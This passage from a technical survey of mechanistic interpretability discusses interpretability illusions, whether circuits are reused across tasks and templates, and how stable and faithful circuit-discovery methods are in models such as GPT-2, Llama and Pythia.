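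Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the "John and Mary" task. They trained one direction in an MLP block to carry the order of the names, then another in the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output. They tested both directions on sentences with new names, objects, places and templates. The table shows how much each swap reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one. A 100% reduction would bring the two names level on average.

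| Activity swapped | Reduction in the right name's lead | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the MLP block, most of the effect depended on activity that the rest of the network cannot read, and swapping the whole block had almost no effect. In the residual stream, where "disconnected" means unreadable by three attention heads that copy the name, all three swaps gave similar results. Makelov and colleagues call the MLP direction an interpretability illusion, and they expect such directions in any MLP block between two components that communicate through the residual stream. They found an effective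 direction even after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "illusion" and see these effects as facts about how networks distribute information. They argue, among other things, that the correct direction in the toy network also counts as an illusion under the test. Removing the disconnected part from the h₃ direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along that vector from x = 5 into x = 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

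That calculation uses a vector shorter than length 1, but the formula for swapping along a direction assumes a length of exactly 1. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling the vector to strengthen their objection, but it brings the output back to 5. The same rescaling gives 5 for the direction between h₁ and h₂, so both directions pass the test. The test is useless in the toy network because there is only one output, and everything connected to it lies along a single direction. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the connected part of the MLP block has up to 768 dimensions.

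Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. They regard a direction that flips 4.2% of answers as a failed search. They note that the right name's lead over the wrong one can fall by half without changing the answer, as when the right name's probability drops from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a signal, so one that removes half of the lead is important even if it rarely flips an answer alone. The two teams agree on the measurements. Wu and colleagues' own search flipped about 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP block.

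Makelov and colleagues experimented on factual recall, for example by changing the Eiffel Tower's location from "Paris" to "Rome". They trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that this matches the network to a trivial algorithm that returns whatever answer the other input had. They recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones.

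These technical points reflect a disagreement about what an explanation is for. Wu and colleagues judge an algorithm by how well it lets researchers control the network's behaviour through interventions. The direction between h₁ and h₂ meets that standard because intervening on it controls the output. But a different kind of intervention distinguishes it from h₃. Setting h₁ and h₂ to zero changes no ordinary output, while setting h₃ to zero makes every output zero. This refutes the claim that the network depends on h₁ and h₂, but not the claim that it depends on h₃.

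Another description is consistent with the results of both interventions. Wu and colleagues observe that copying *x* can also be written as x − x + x, where two of the terms cancel. In the toy network this amounts to choosing different axes for the same three numbers, so no intervention can refute it. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the toy network, but find it implausible that so many MLP blocks in GPT-2 would contain strong signals that cancel almost exactly, especially as the effect does not depend on the blocks' weights.

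### Interventions that create impossible states

The dormant neuron matters only because the swap puts the network in a state that no input produces. On ordinary inputs the toy network's activity is always (x, 0, x), and the swap makes it (3, 2, 1). The look-up map for XOR also relies on such states. Swapping part of a layer can create a combination of activity that no input produces, although Wu and colleagues write that interchange interventions stay within the range that inputs produce. That is guaranteed only when the whole layer is swapped.

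Excluding every unreachable state would be too strict, because many of the candidates researchers want to separate would stay tied. Swapping h₃ alone is the correct intervention, but it produces (1, 0, 5), which no input produces either. In the OR network, forcing one node to 1 while the other stays at 0 exposes the missing half of each one-node circuit, but that combination also never occurs normally.

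A less strict rule would require each component to take a value that it has on some real input, even if the combination of values is new. Swapping h₃ meets this condition because 5 is a normal value for h₃, but the misleading swap does not, because h₂ is always 0 on real inputs. However, the result depends on how the researcher divides the network into components, and rotating the axes could reverse it. Makelov and colleagues defend the usual boundaries between attention heads and MLP blocks by arguing that researchers have found these components doing different kinds of work.

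An explanation's success is weak evidence that the network works as described on ordinary inputs if that success depends on putting the network into unusual states. An explanation that fails only in such states may still describe ordinary behaviour correctly, but it doesn't fully account for what the weights can do.

### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers can use unfamiliar inputs to test predictions without creating impossible states. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked whether knowing a model's mechanism helps predict when its answers will be wrong. They mainly studied Meta's language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks whose algorithms earlier work had at least partly identified. They changed the prompts in ways that should not matter, such as adding typos, translating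 names or rewording the template.

Their most successful method checks whether the mechanism still works on a new input. It takes the activity that encodes an important variable on that input and inserts it into runs on inputs the model answers correctly. If the outputs change as the algorithm implies, the method predicts that the model's answer to the new input is correct. The score is the chance that the method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

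On the "John and Mary" task, changing the language of the names lowered the model's accuracy from 98% to 83%. The method scored 0.997 at predicting which answers were right, while the model's own confidence scored 0.767 at best. In a task about whether a price falls between two limits, the dollar sign was replaced with a lira sign, and the method scored 0.856 and the model's confidence 0.631. The method scored highest on eight of the ten changes.

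Huang and colleagues suggest that if two parts of the network match a variable with similar IIA, a researcher might prefer the one that better predicts whether the answer is correct. This could narrow the candidate set, because some activity in early layers had a high IIA but predicted correctness poorly.

It is less clear that the preferred candidate would be the true one. The early activity probably predicts poorly because the model computes it successfully whether or not its final answer is right. A step that never fails can still be essential to the mechanism, so the tie-breaker would tend to favour the steps where mistakes happen. Huang and colleagues also took the algorithms from earlier work and did not compare rival algorithms.

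### Bounding the error over a declared set

Because the result depends heavily on which interventions count, researchers should specify them in advance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) builds a statistical method around this requirement. The researcher declares a distribution of inputs, a distribution of interventions, and a way to score each test from 0 to 1, such as giving a disagreement a 1. The method then bounds the average score over both distributions, including interventions that nobody has run.

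If the number of tests, *n*, is fixed beforehand, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true average lies within

√(log(2/δ) / 2n)

of the average in the sample. For 95% confidence and 1,000 tests, this is about 0.043. If an explanation disagreed with the network on 5% of those tests, its error over the whole declared set would be at most about 9.3%.

The formula fails if the researcher keeps checking the results and stops when they look good. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which hold at every sample size at once. The simplest version divides the permitted chance of error among all possible stopping points, giving δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²) to the *n*th. At 1,000 tests this widens the margin from 0.043 to about 0.095. A more complex version gives narrower margins when the scores vary little, and in Asiaee's experiments it needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests.

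The researcher may also search for failures during the evaluation. If an intervention makes up 1% of the declared distribution but 10% of the tests, each of its results is weighted by one tenth, so the average still reflects the declared distribution.

These bounds also let a researcher test many candidates together. With the fixed-size formula, estimating one candidate's error to within 0.05 at 95% confidence takes about 740 tests. Dividing δ by 45,500 to cover that many candidates raises this to about 2,900, provided that they all make predictions about the same interventions. The extra tests needed for a large candidate set are therefore a modest burden compared with listing the candidates and finding interventions that separate them.

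Asiaee tested simplified versions of a network that recognizes handwritten digits, including one that kept 256 of the 512 neurons in a layer. When each retained neuron had a 10% chance of receiving its value from another image, this version agreed with the original network 99% of the time, and 64 tests were enough to certify at least 90% agreement. When the chance was 50%, agreement fell to 69%, and none of the simplified versions reached the 90% threshold. Calling an explanation 99% faithful therefore means little without specifying the interventions used to test it.

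The method did not separate circuits for the "John and Mary" task in GPT-2 small. Asiaee ran the model on a corrupted sentence, gave a circuit's heads their activity from the original sentence, and measured how much of the correct name's lead returned. Circuits of 3, 7, 9, 11 and 13 heads all restored between 96% and 97% of it, and each passed the 90% threshold after 102 to 118 tests. Certifying all five does not show which heads the model uses. Asiaee notes that the method reliably estimates a chosen quantity but does not establish whether an explanation captures the causal structure.

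## Is reuse across tasks and prompts evidence for a mechanism?

In GPT-2 small, circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads can all pass the same test on the "John and Mary" sentences. One way to choose among them is to prefer the circuit whose parts also explain the model's behaviour on other tasks. The argument is that a wrong explanation is less likely to pass the tests for several tasks than for one. If it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the tests for each of two tasks, and the tests are independent, its chance of passing both is one in a million.

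The tests may not be independent, though, because two tasks can share a step that has nothing to do with the explanation, such as turning the last layer's activity into a word. Any part that performs this step will matter for both tasks. It also matters whether the tasks share components, connections between components, or an algorithm, since they can share any one of these without the others.

### The same heads in two tasks

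Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of GPT-2 small. On the "John and Mary" task, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Inhibition heads then suppress attention to that name, and mover heads copy the other name. The Colored Objects task lists items such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the colour of the pencil, so the repeated word is "pencil". "Content gatherer" heads pass on what the question asked about, which directs the mover heads towards "blue". The repetition therefore steers the mover heads towards the answer in Colored Objects, but away from a wrong answer in the "John and Mary" task.

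Together, the two circuits contain 32 distinct heads, and 25 of these are in both, an overlap of 78%. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, so two random sets of the same sizes would share about two. Merullo and colleagues point out that a known circuit for comparing years has essentially nothing in common with the "John and Mary" circuit in GPT-2 small.

They then used one task's circuit to repair the other. GPT-2 Medium always answered the colour question with one of the three listed colours, but it was right only 49.6% of the time. Its inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. The researchers forced three inhibition heads to attend to the two wrong colours, and did the same with a "negative mover" head, which lowers the score of any word it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the change introduced no new mistakes.

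Part of this gain is unsurprising, because the researchers had to know the right answer to pick out the wrong colours, and lowering the scores of wrong answers helps. The negative mover head alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. The inhibition heads alone raised it to 81.5%, which is more informative because they work mainly through other heads. As the "John and Mary" explanation predicts, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the output roughly tripled. This is much better evidence than the overlap, because the explanation correctly predicted the effect of an intervention on a task that nobody had used to develop it.

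### Combining circuits

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, studied tasks designed to be related. They trained a model with about 58 million parameters to perform ten operations on strings of symbols, including copying a string, reversing it, repeating it, and "echo", which repeats only the last symbol. They then found a circuit of individual neuron activations for each operation.

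Most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard index between 0.20 and 0.30 (the number of shared parts divided by the number of parts in either circuit). This is weak evidence of reuse, because large circuits overlap by chance. The largest circuit kept 39% of the activations, and two random sets of that size would have an index of about 0.24. Three circuits overlapped more, with indices of 0.36 to 0.42. They reverse a string, swap its first and last symbols, or move its first symbol to the end. Yet these three did worse on other tasks than most of the circuits, so a high overlap did not mean that one circuit could perform another's task.

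Running a circuit on a different task is a more direct test, but an averaged score can be misleading. Mondorf and colleagues found that the copying circuit had a faithfulness of 0.64 on the swapping task when averaged over the whole answer, but 0.01 on the symbols where the two tasks require different answers.

Mondorf and colleagues also merged circuits. Neither the circuit for repeating nor the one for reversing could perform echo, but the merged circuit got 78% of the answers right. The circuits may be building blocks, but the full model can already perform all ten operations, and a merged circuit keeps more of the model, so some abilities might return because fewer parts are missing. A fair comparison would add the same number of random parts. Merging could also lower accuracy. The reversing circuit reversed up to 96% of strings correctly, but only 45% after the researchers merged it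 with the swapping circuit.

### Parts that every task needs

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether shared parts reflect a shared algorithm or are just parts that every task needs. They extracted circuits from five language models for six tasks, including addition, the "John and Mary" task and school science questions. They call a circuit consistent if the same parts recur across examples of a task, and specific if removing it harms that task more than removing another task's circuit does.

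| Parts of the circuit | Share of an example's circuit that recurs in at least half of the examples | Extra accuracy lost when a task loses its own circuit rather than another's |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Individual MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

A second search method gave the same contrast. Circuits made of whole heads and blocks were consistent across examples but not specific to a task, even for tasks as different as addition and science questions, while neuron circuits were specific to a task but changed from example to example. In one model, Gemma-2-2B, circuits made of SAE features behaved much like neuron circuits.

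In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks, and one of the three attention heads mostly attended to the start of the text. A component like this will appear in almost any circuit, so finding it in two tasks is little evidence of how the model does either one. The parts that tasks did not share were usually uninformative too. Addition was an exception, because removing the parts found only in its circuit eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on addition but only 25% on the other tasks.

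Li and Subramani's objection applies less to the 25 shared heads in GPT-2 Medium, because Merullo and colleagues counted only attention heads and the most widely shared components are MLP blocks. But both of Merullo and colleagues' tasks end by copying a word from the prompt, and any such task might use the same mover heads. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) describes a similar limit on its own results. Attention heads selected on a symbolic version of a task also affected an ordinary-language version. But both versions required a yes-or-no answer, so the heads might be shared either because they weigh evidence or because they produce the answer.

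### One task, several circuits

Even if reuse across tasks can be misleading, a circuit should at least work for different wordings of one task. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, examined this with subject–verb agreement, where the model has to choose a verb form that matches the subject. They used 1,000 prompts written in many templates and identified a circuit separately for each. Their method changes the input in small steps from a sentence that requires the other verb form to the original sentence. It scores each connection by its contribution to the resulting change in the output, then keeps the highest-scoring connections.

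In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost nothing across groups. The circuits also depended on the template in Pythia-160M and for two other tasks, including "John and Mary". Wu, Tonin and Cevher conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, since people can always write new templates.

The grammar may account for some of this difference. In the prompt "The teachers the parent", the last word determines the verb. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", the word that determines the verb is several words back, so attention heads have to carry the information forward. People may regard these as one task even though the model needs different steps for each.

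Wu, Tonin and Cevher used these two prompts to show how a circuit can fail on a new template. The two circuits had 754 and 712 connections, with a Jaccard index of 0.13. On "The teachers the parent", the full model gave the right verb forms 0.12 more probability than the wrong ones. With the circuit for the other prompt, the difference was −0.22. They interpret this as the circuit pushing the model in the wrong direction. However, their test gives everything outside the circuit the activity it has on "The teachers the parents", which calls for the opposite verb form, so a circuit that did nothing would probably produce a negative difference too. The result shows that the circuit failed on the new template, but not that it had the reverse effect.

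Wu, Tonin and Cevher found no strong evidence that sparse training forces a network to use one circuit for all templates of a task. They tested the weight-sparse Python models of Gao and colleagues, comparing the sparse and dense models with the closest prediction error and using circuits of about 5% of all connections. For closing quotation marks, the average overlap between templates was 0.31 in the sparse model and 0.37 in the dense one. For a task about "else" and "elif", it was 0.39 in both. Greater sparsity did raise the overlap between templates, but it also raised the overlap between different tasks. The sparser models may simply have had fewer parts to use for any task.

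These overlaps are still far above the roughly 0.03 expected by chance, so the separation between templates in GPT-2 small is not universal. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* also cites Nainani and colleagues (2024), who found that variants of the "John and Mary" prompt use the same circuit with additional input connections.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. This would help people predict where an intervention will work. But all of a task's prompts would then engage the same circuit by definition, so reuse across them could no longer count as evidence for the circuit.

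*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco et al., 2026) reports another kind of variation. Its method traces which signals make each attention head attend where it does. On the "John and Mary" task, the circuits for individual prompts formed distinct clusters, or prompt families, and the heads received systematically different signals across families, corresponding to different ways of identifying the right name. When given the task in four languages, the model reused components, but the signals between them were often specific to one language. A list of shared heads would not show either difference.

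### Different connections, same mechanism

Circuits can also look different but do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied this by keeping the task and template fixed and changing only how common the words were in the training data. Each prompt is a random list of 16 words followed by the first five again, and the model has to predict the sixth word. They used five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. For each model, they ran three searches on fresh prompts in each of four word-frequency bands and a mixed condition, which produced 75 circuits in total.

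To remove a connection, the search gives it the activity from a corrupted prompt, which has random words in place of the repeated ones.

Judging by their connections, the circuits seemed to specialize in common or rare words. In every model, circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, by 0.013 to 0.032 in Jaccard index. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were bigger than circuits for common words. The share of a circuit's connections that appeared in all five conditions fell from 74% in the smallest model to 27% in the largest.

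To find out whether this specialization was real, Bayat Makou and colleagues used a cross-condition transfer test. They started with the core of connections common to all five conditions and added the connections found in only one condition, such as rare words. They then measured how much accuracy rose on that condition and on the others:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions ÷ gain on the condition the connections came from

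Transfer efficiency would be near 0 for connections that help only with rare words and 1 for connections that help equally with all words. In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own condition and 73.3 points on the others, an efficiency of 97%. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by one point. Across the five models, transfer efficiency ranged from 81% to 97%.

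Two more results support the same conclusion. In the four larger models, the researchers replaced the activity at the last word with activity from a prompt in another frequency band. The model then gave the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, essentially as often as when both prompts came from the same band. They also built a circuit from the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions. In the models with more than 70 million parameters, this shared circuit recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance.

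Circuits can differ in structure but not in function. Suppose a behaviour needs any two of three connections, r, s and t. A search that removes unnecessary connections will drop one and then stop. Slight differences between prompts can determine which one it drops, so repeated searches may return {r, s}, {r, t} and {s, t}. Any two of these circuits have a Jaccard index of only one third, but each works on every prompt. The universal core, made up of connections found in all three circuits, is empty, while the majority core, made up of connections found in most of them, contains r, s and t. The same pattern appeared in the largest Pythia model, where the universal core recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy and the majority core recovered nearly all of it. In the example, the majority core is also a better account of the mechanism than any single circuit, because the network uses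 all three connections.

### Checking the transfer test

To check whether the transfer test could detect circuits that are not interchangeable, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt signaled whether to copy a word from the prompt or to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table. Seven of the transformers learned both rules. In six of these, disabling attention heads impaired only the copying and disabling MLP blocks impaired only the memorized answers, which confirmed that the mechanisms were different. The researchers then applied the same search and transfer test to those six.

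| Measure | Word frequency, five Pythia models | Two rules, six small transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index within a condition | 0.39 to 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Jaccard index between conditions | 0.37 to 0.76 | 0.21 |
| Transfer efficiency | 81% to 97% | −6% |

Connections for one rule slightly reduced accuracy on the other, so the test can detect separate mechanisms. But the two rules depend on entirely different types of component. The experiment doesn't show whether the test could also distinguish rival mechanisms that share most of their parts, which might be harder to tell apart.

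The method of evaluation also affects the answer. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the connections that the search selected. Source-level evaluation, which is more common, keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected connection. If a search selects one of a head's 200 outgoing connections, source-level evaluation keeps all 200. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that source-level evaluation raised the apparent accuracy of the universal core by 22 to 85 percentage points. Because it restores missing connections, it can make an incomplete circuit look almost perfect and hide differences between circuits.

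A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement gave transfer efficiencies of 94% to 99%. It varied how common the nouns were but kept the sentence pattern fixed, so its results are compatible with the template groups that Wu, Tonin and Cevher found on the same task. Together, the two studies suggest that the mechanism usually stays the same when the words change but may differ between templates. Settling the second point would require a transfer test between the template groups, because interchangeable circuits can also have low overlap.

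The frequency study doesn't rule out some specialization. In the copying task, connections had a small advantage on their own band, between 1.6 and 2.9 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when the researchers set removed connections to zero instead, but this also reduced the larger models' accuracy to near chance, which left little to measure. The circuits also don't record where in the prompt a connection matters, so two bands could use the same connection at different positions.

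### When reuse helps to choose

Even when a network does reuse a part, preferring reused parts can favour the wrong explanation. Suppose the four-neuron XOR network has a second output that reads only Q, and so computes AND. The explanation of XOR that uses P and Q now shares a neuron with the explanation of AND, while the one that uses X and Y does not. A researcher who prefers reused parts will choose P and Q. But the XOR output is still P − 2Q + X + Y, so it depends on all four neurons as much as before. The second task is evidence about Q's role in AND, not about how the network computes XOR.

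Reuse narrows the candidate explanations when one predicts what a part will do in the second task and a rival predicts something else. The inhibition heads are the best example here, because the "John and Mary" explanation predicted how the mover heads would respond to them in the colour task, and a theory in which the inhibition heads merely recognize names would not have. The second task then works as a set of interventions that had not been tried, and the evidence comes from the successful prediction.

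If the only evidence is that two circuits share a part, researchers have to rule out that the part is general-purpose. They can check whether it also appears in circuits for unrelated tasks, and whether removing it harms those tasks as much. A circuit that transfers should also get the right answer where the two tasks require different outputs, which the copying circuit failed to do on the swapping task. A larger circuit may transfer simply because it retains more of the network. In the largest Pythia model, circuits for rarer words reached 92% accuracy on more common words, but circuits for common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits.

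Without such tests, a preference for reuse is reliable only to the extent that training produces shared mechanisms. Li and Subramani suggest that training may encourage reusable parts because they help a model generalize. The template groups in GPT-2 small suggest instead that the model uses separate routes for what people regard as one task. Méloux and colleagues found many explanations that passed every test, even in small networks that learned several logic functions at once.

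## Do repeated searches find the same circuit?

Before testing a circuit on other tasks or templates, a researcher can check whether a second search on the original task finds it again. If two searches return different circuits, at most one circuit can be the complete mechanism.

### A circuit as an estimate

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, compare circuit discovery to estimating a quantity from a sample, as an opinion poll does. A typical search has three steps:

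1. Score every connection on each sample prompt. The score is how much the model's output changes when the connection receives the activity it has on a corrupted prompt, such as one that calls for a different answer.
2. Average each connection's scores over all the prompts.
3. Keep the connections with the highest averages and discard the rest.

Each step can make the result vary. The averages depend on which prompts the researcher sampled, and a small difference in those averages can change what the final cut leaves in the circuit.

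The scores are usually approximate. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, and scoring one connection exactly on one prompt takes two runs of the model, so scoring them all on 1,000 prompts would take about 65 million runs. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the scores at once from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each activity changes. A refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several steps between the corrupted prompt and the original.

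Méloux and colleagues computed exact scores for GPT-2 small on two tasks, the "John and Mary" sentences and a task where the model must complete a year with a later one. The standard deviation of a connection's score across prompts was typically about half its average score. With EAP, it was often larger than the average. Averaging over 100 prompts would reduce an error as large as the average to about 10% of it, which is still enough to affect whether a connection close to the cutoff is included, but not one far from it.

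### Measuring the overlap

The usual measure of agreement between two circuits is the Jaccard index, the share of their combined connections that both contain.

Suppose a search scores three connections on two prompts and keeps the two with the highest averages.

| Connection | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 9 | 8 | 8.5 |
| v | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| w | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |

The search returns {u, v} when run on both prompts and {u, w} when run on prompt 2 alone. The circuits share one of three connections in total, so their Jaccard index is 1/3.

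Bootstrap resampling estimates how much a circuit depends on the sample of prompts. It repeatedly draws a new set of the same size from the existing prompts, allowing repeats, and reruns the search on each set. Here, a quarter of the draws contain only prompt 2 and return {u, w}, and the rest return {u, v}. The average Jaccard index between two such searches on the same network is 0.75.

The index falls quickly as circuits diverge. Two circuits of equal size share 89% of their connections at an index of 0.8 and 72% at an index of 0.56.

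### New prompts and new settings

Méloux and colleagues repeated searches on GPT-2 small and two versions of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, using the "John and Mary" task, the year task and subject–verb agreement. The average Jaccard index was 0.56 across 100 bootstrap resamples, compared with 0.79 for newly generated prompts and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. They suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to rewording than individual connections are to sampling noise. The higher score for new prompts is odd, though, because generating them also introduces sampling noise. The paraphrase average also leaves out subject–verb agreement.

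Changing the search settings could produce circuits with little overlap. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two searches on the year task differed in how they combined the scores and in what they substituted for removed activity. They returned circuits of 28 and 10 connections that shared three, an index of 0.086. On the "John and Mary" task, two variants of EAP-IG returned circuits of six and nine connections that shared one, an index of 0.071.

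These circuits were also poor explanations. Each "John and Mary" circuit gave a different answer from the full model on 69% of prompts, and each year circuit did so on about 20%. Disagreement between circuits that fail the tests is weak evidence about the size of the candidate set.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Some useful circuits would not meet this threshold. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeatedly searched for circuits on the copying task, the results did not meet it in any model, yet a circuit found on one set of prompts kept 99% to 102% of its accuracy on another set.

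### Thousands of defensible analyses

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems work. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale asked whether two competent analysts using circuit discovery for this purpose would write compatible descriptions. Mahale listed seven choices an analyst has to make, including how to score connections, what to replace removed activity with, how to measure the circuit's performance and where to set the cutoff. The options for each choice all came from published implementations. Mahale pre-registered the analysis and the success criteria before running the main experiment.

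The grid had 15,840 combinations of options for the "John and Mary" task on GPT-2 small. No circuit met the performance threshold in 8,279 of them, which left 7,561 circuits. The median Jaccard index between two of these circuits was 0.04, and the mean was 0.14. Only 1% of pairs had an index above 0.8. The overlap was well above chance, since two random circuits of 200 connections, the median size, would have an index of about 0.003.

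A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers dominate it and whether it uses few or many components. Two randomly chosen analyses produced different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement, from 41% of the analyses, was that the behaviour depends mainly on early layers and many components. The second most common, from 28%, was that it depends on late layers and few components.

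Much of this contradiction comes from the size of the circuits. At least two thirds of the analyses behind the most common statement returned circuits of 10,000 connections, nearly a third of the model. Such a circuit probably touches almost every component, so its assigned layer band gives little information about where the behaviour happens. When Mahale dropped size from the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, the disagreement rate was much lower, at 27%. But these disagreements were still about the basic question of whether the behaviour belongs to early, middle or late layers.

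Size also distorted the comparison with random circuits. Among circuits of equal size, the real ones disagreed 27% of the time and the random ones 42%, so the searches do find something about the model, even though their results vary. Across all pairs, the real search seemed less consistent than chance, because the statements from Mahale's random circuits, drawn in the same sizes as the real ones, differed in 68% of pairs. That figure is misleading because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches all 156 attention heads and MLP blocks, and therefore always produces the same statement.

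Fixing the way analysts measure performance reduced the disagreement most, but only from 73% to 59%. Fixing the seed, which selects the prompts, reduced it by about 0.1 percentage points. Nearly all the variation in this grid came from the analysts' choices, so larger samples of prompts would have done little to reduce it. The grid covers one model and one task. Mahale has registered a replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026.

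### Are the differing circuits interchangeable?

In the copying experiments of Bayat Makou and colleagues, circuits with different connections turned out to be variants of one mechanism. Mahale argues that this does not explain the differences in the grid, because the circuits there got different prompts right. Two circuits gave the same verdict (both right or both wrong) on 60% of prompts, but two unrelated circuits would also agree often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

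κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two circuits that are each right on a random 90% of prompts agree 82% of the time by chance, so for them 82% agreement gives a kappa of 0 and perfect agreement gives 1. The kappa in Mahale's grid was 0.015.

Some of the conflict probably comes from differences in circuit quality. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits were right about 51% of the time, close to chance for a choice between two names. Two circuits that choose at random can't agree more than chance allows. In the copying study, by contrast, every circuit except those from the smallest model kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy.

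The search methods also differed. Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC, which removes connections one at a time. Mahale's grid used EAP and related methods, which rank connections separately, so the highest-ranked ones may not join up into a working pathway. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tried EAP-IG with circuits as small as ACDC's, it recovered only 2% to 15% of the accuracy of their four larger models, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC.

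Weak circuits can't be the whole explanation, however, because kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, including sizes where Mahale's circuits were about 95% accurate. Those circuits made their few mistakes on different prompts, and the copying circuits may have done the same. Pairs of copying circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples, close to the 79% to 92% expected if circuits with their average accuracies (88% to 96%) made mistakes independently. The evidence that the copying circuits share a mechanism comes instead from the transfer and activation-swapping tests.

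The two studies therefore used "interchangeable" in different senses. Two incomplete copies of one mechanism can perform equally well and still fail on different prompts, because each lacks different connections. Running the transfer test on the most accurate circuits in Mahale's grid would show whether they are incomplete copies of one mechanism. The tasks might also matter, because GPT-2 small has backup heads for the "John and Mary" sentences and receives different signals for different prompts.

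### A more accurate score

One remedy is to reduce the error in the scores. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found a flaw in the way EAP-IG calculates them. It multiplies the total change in a connection's activity by the average gradient, which loses track of when the activity changed. Their method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), multiplies the change in each step by the gradient in that step and adds up the results:

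EAP-IG score = (total change in activity) × (average gradient)

CEAP score = sum over steps of (change in activity × gradient)

They illustrate the difference with an output that sums two branches. As the input moves from its corrupted value to its original one in three steps, the branches behave as follows.

| Branch | Change in activity at each step | Gradient at each step | True effect on output | CEAP score | EAP-IG score |
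|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/3, 1, 1/3 | 1, 0, 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 10/9 |
| Second | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first branch changes most in the middle step, when its activity has no effect on the output. EAP-IG still counts that change and ranks the first branch above the second, which matters more. Wu, Tonin and Cevher proved that conductance always ranks branches correctly when the output is a sum of them. Whole networks are more complicated, but every component of a transformer adds its output to a running total.

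One study measured stability by drawing four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and comparing the resulting circuits. It did this for four models and three tasks, treating different templates separately. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples about as much as EAP-IG's, or more.

The circuits were not consistently more faithful, though. Wu, Tonin and Cevher point out that both methods calculate scores while all the activity changes together, so the scores do not account for the faithfulness test freezing everything outside the circuit. They also acknowledge that a method could get perfect overlap by returning the same circuit for every task, so they checked that CEAP's circuits still reproduced the model's behaviour.

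### Leaving out borderline components

Another remedy is to keep only the components that a search finds almost every time. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) randomly delete some of the examples, run the search on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. For image classifiers, a component enters the circuit if it appears in more than 95% of the runs. If it appears in fewer than 5%, the method certifies that it is outside the circuit. In between, the method abstains and leaves the component out without a certificate.

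The vote comes with a mathematical guarantee. In the image experiments, the procedure deletes each example with a probability of 60%. If someone swaps one image for another, 60% of the runs would have deleted that image anyway, so the swap can change at most 40% of the votes. A component with more than 95% of the votes therefore keeps more than 55%. In general, a threshold τ and a deletion probability *p* protect the majority against *r* added, removed or swapped examples, where

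r = log(1.5 − τ) ÷ log p, rounded down

Anani and colleagues claim that the certified circuit itself will not change, but their proof covers only the majority vote. For example, with τ = 0.95 and *p* = 0.6, a component whose share drops from 96% to 60% still has a majority, but it falls below the threshold and leaves the circuit.

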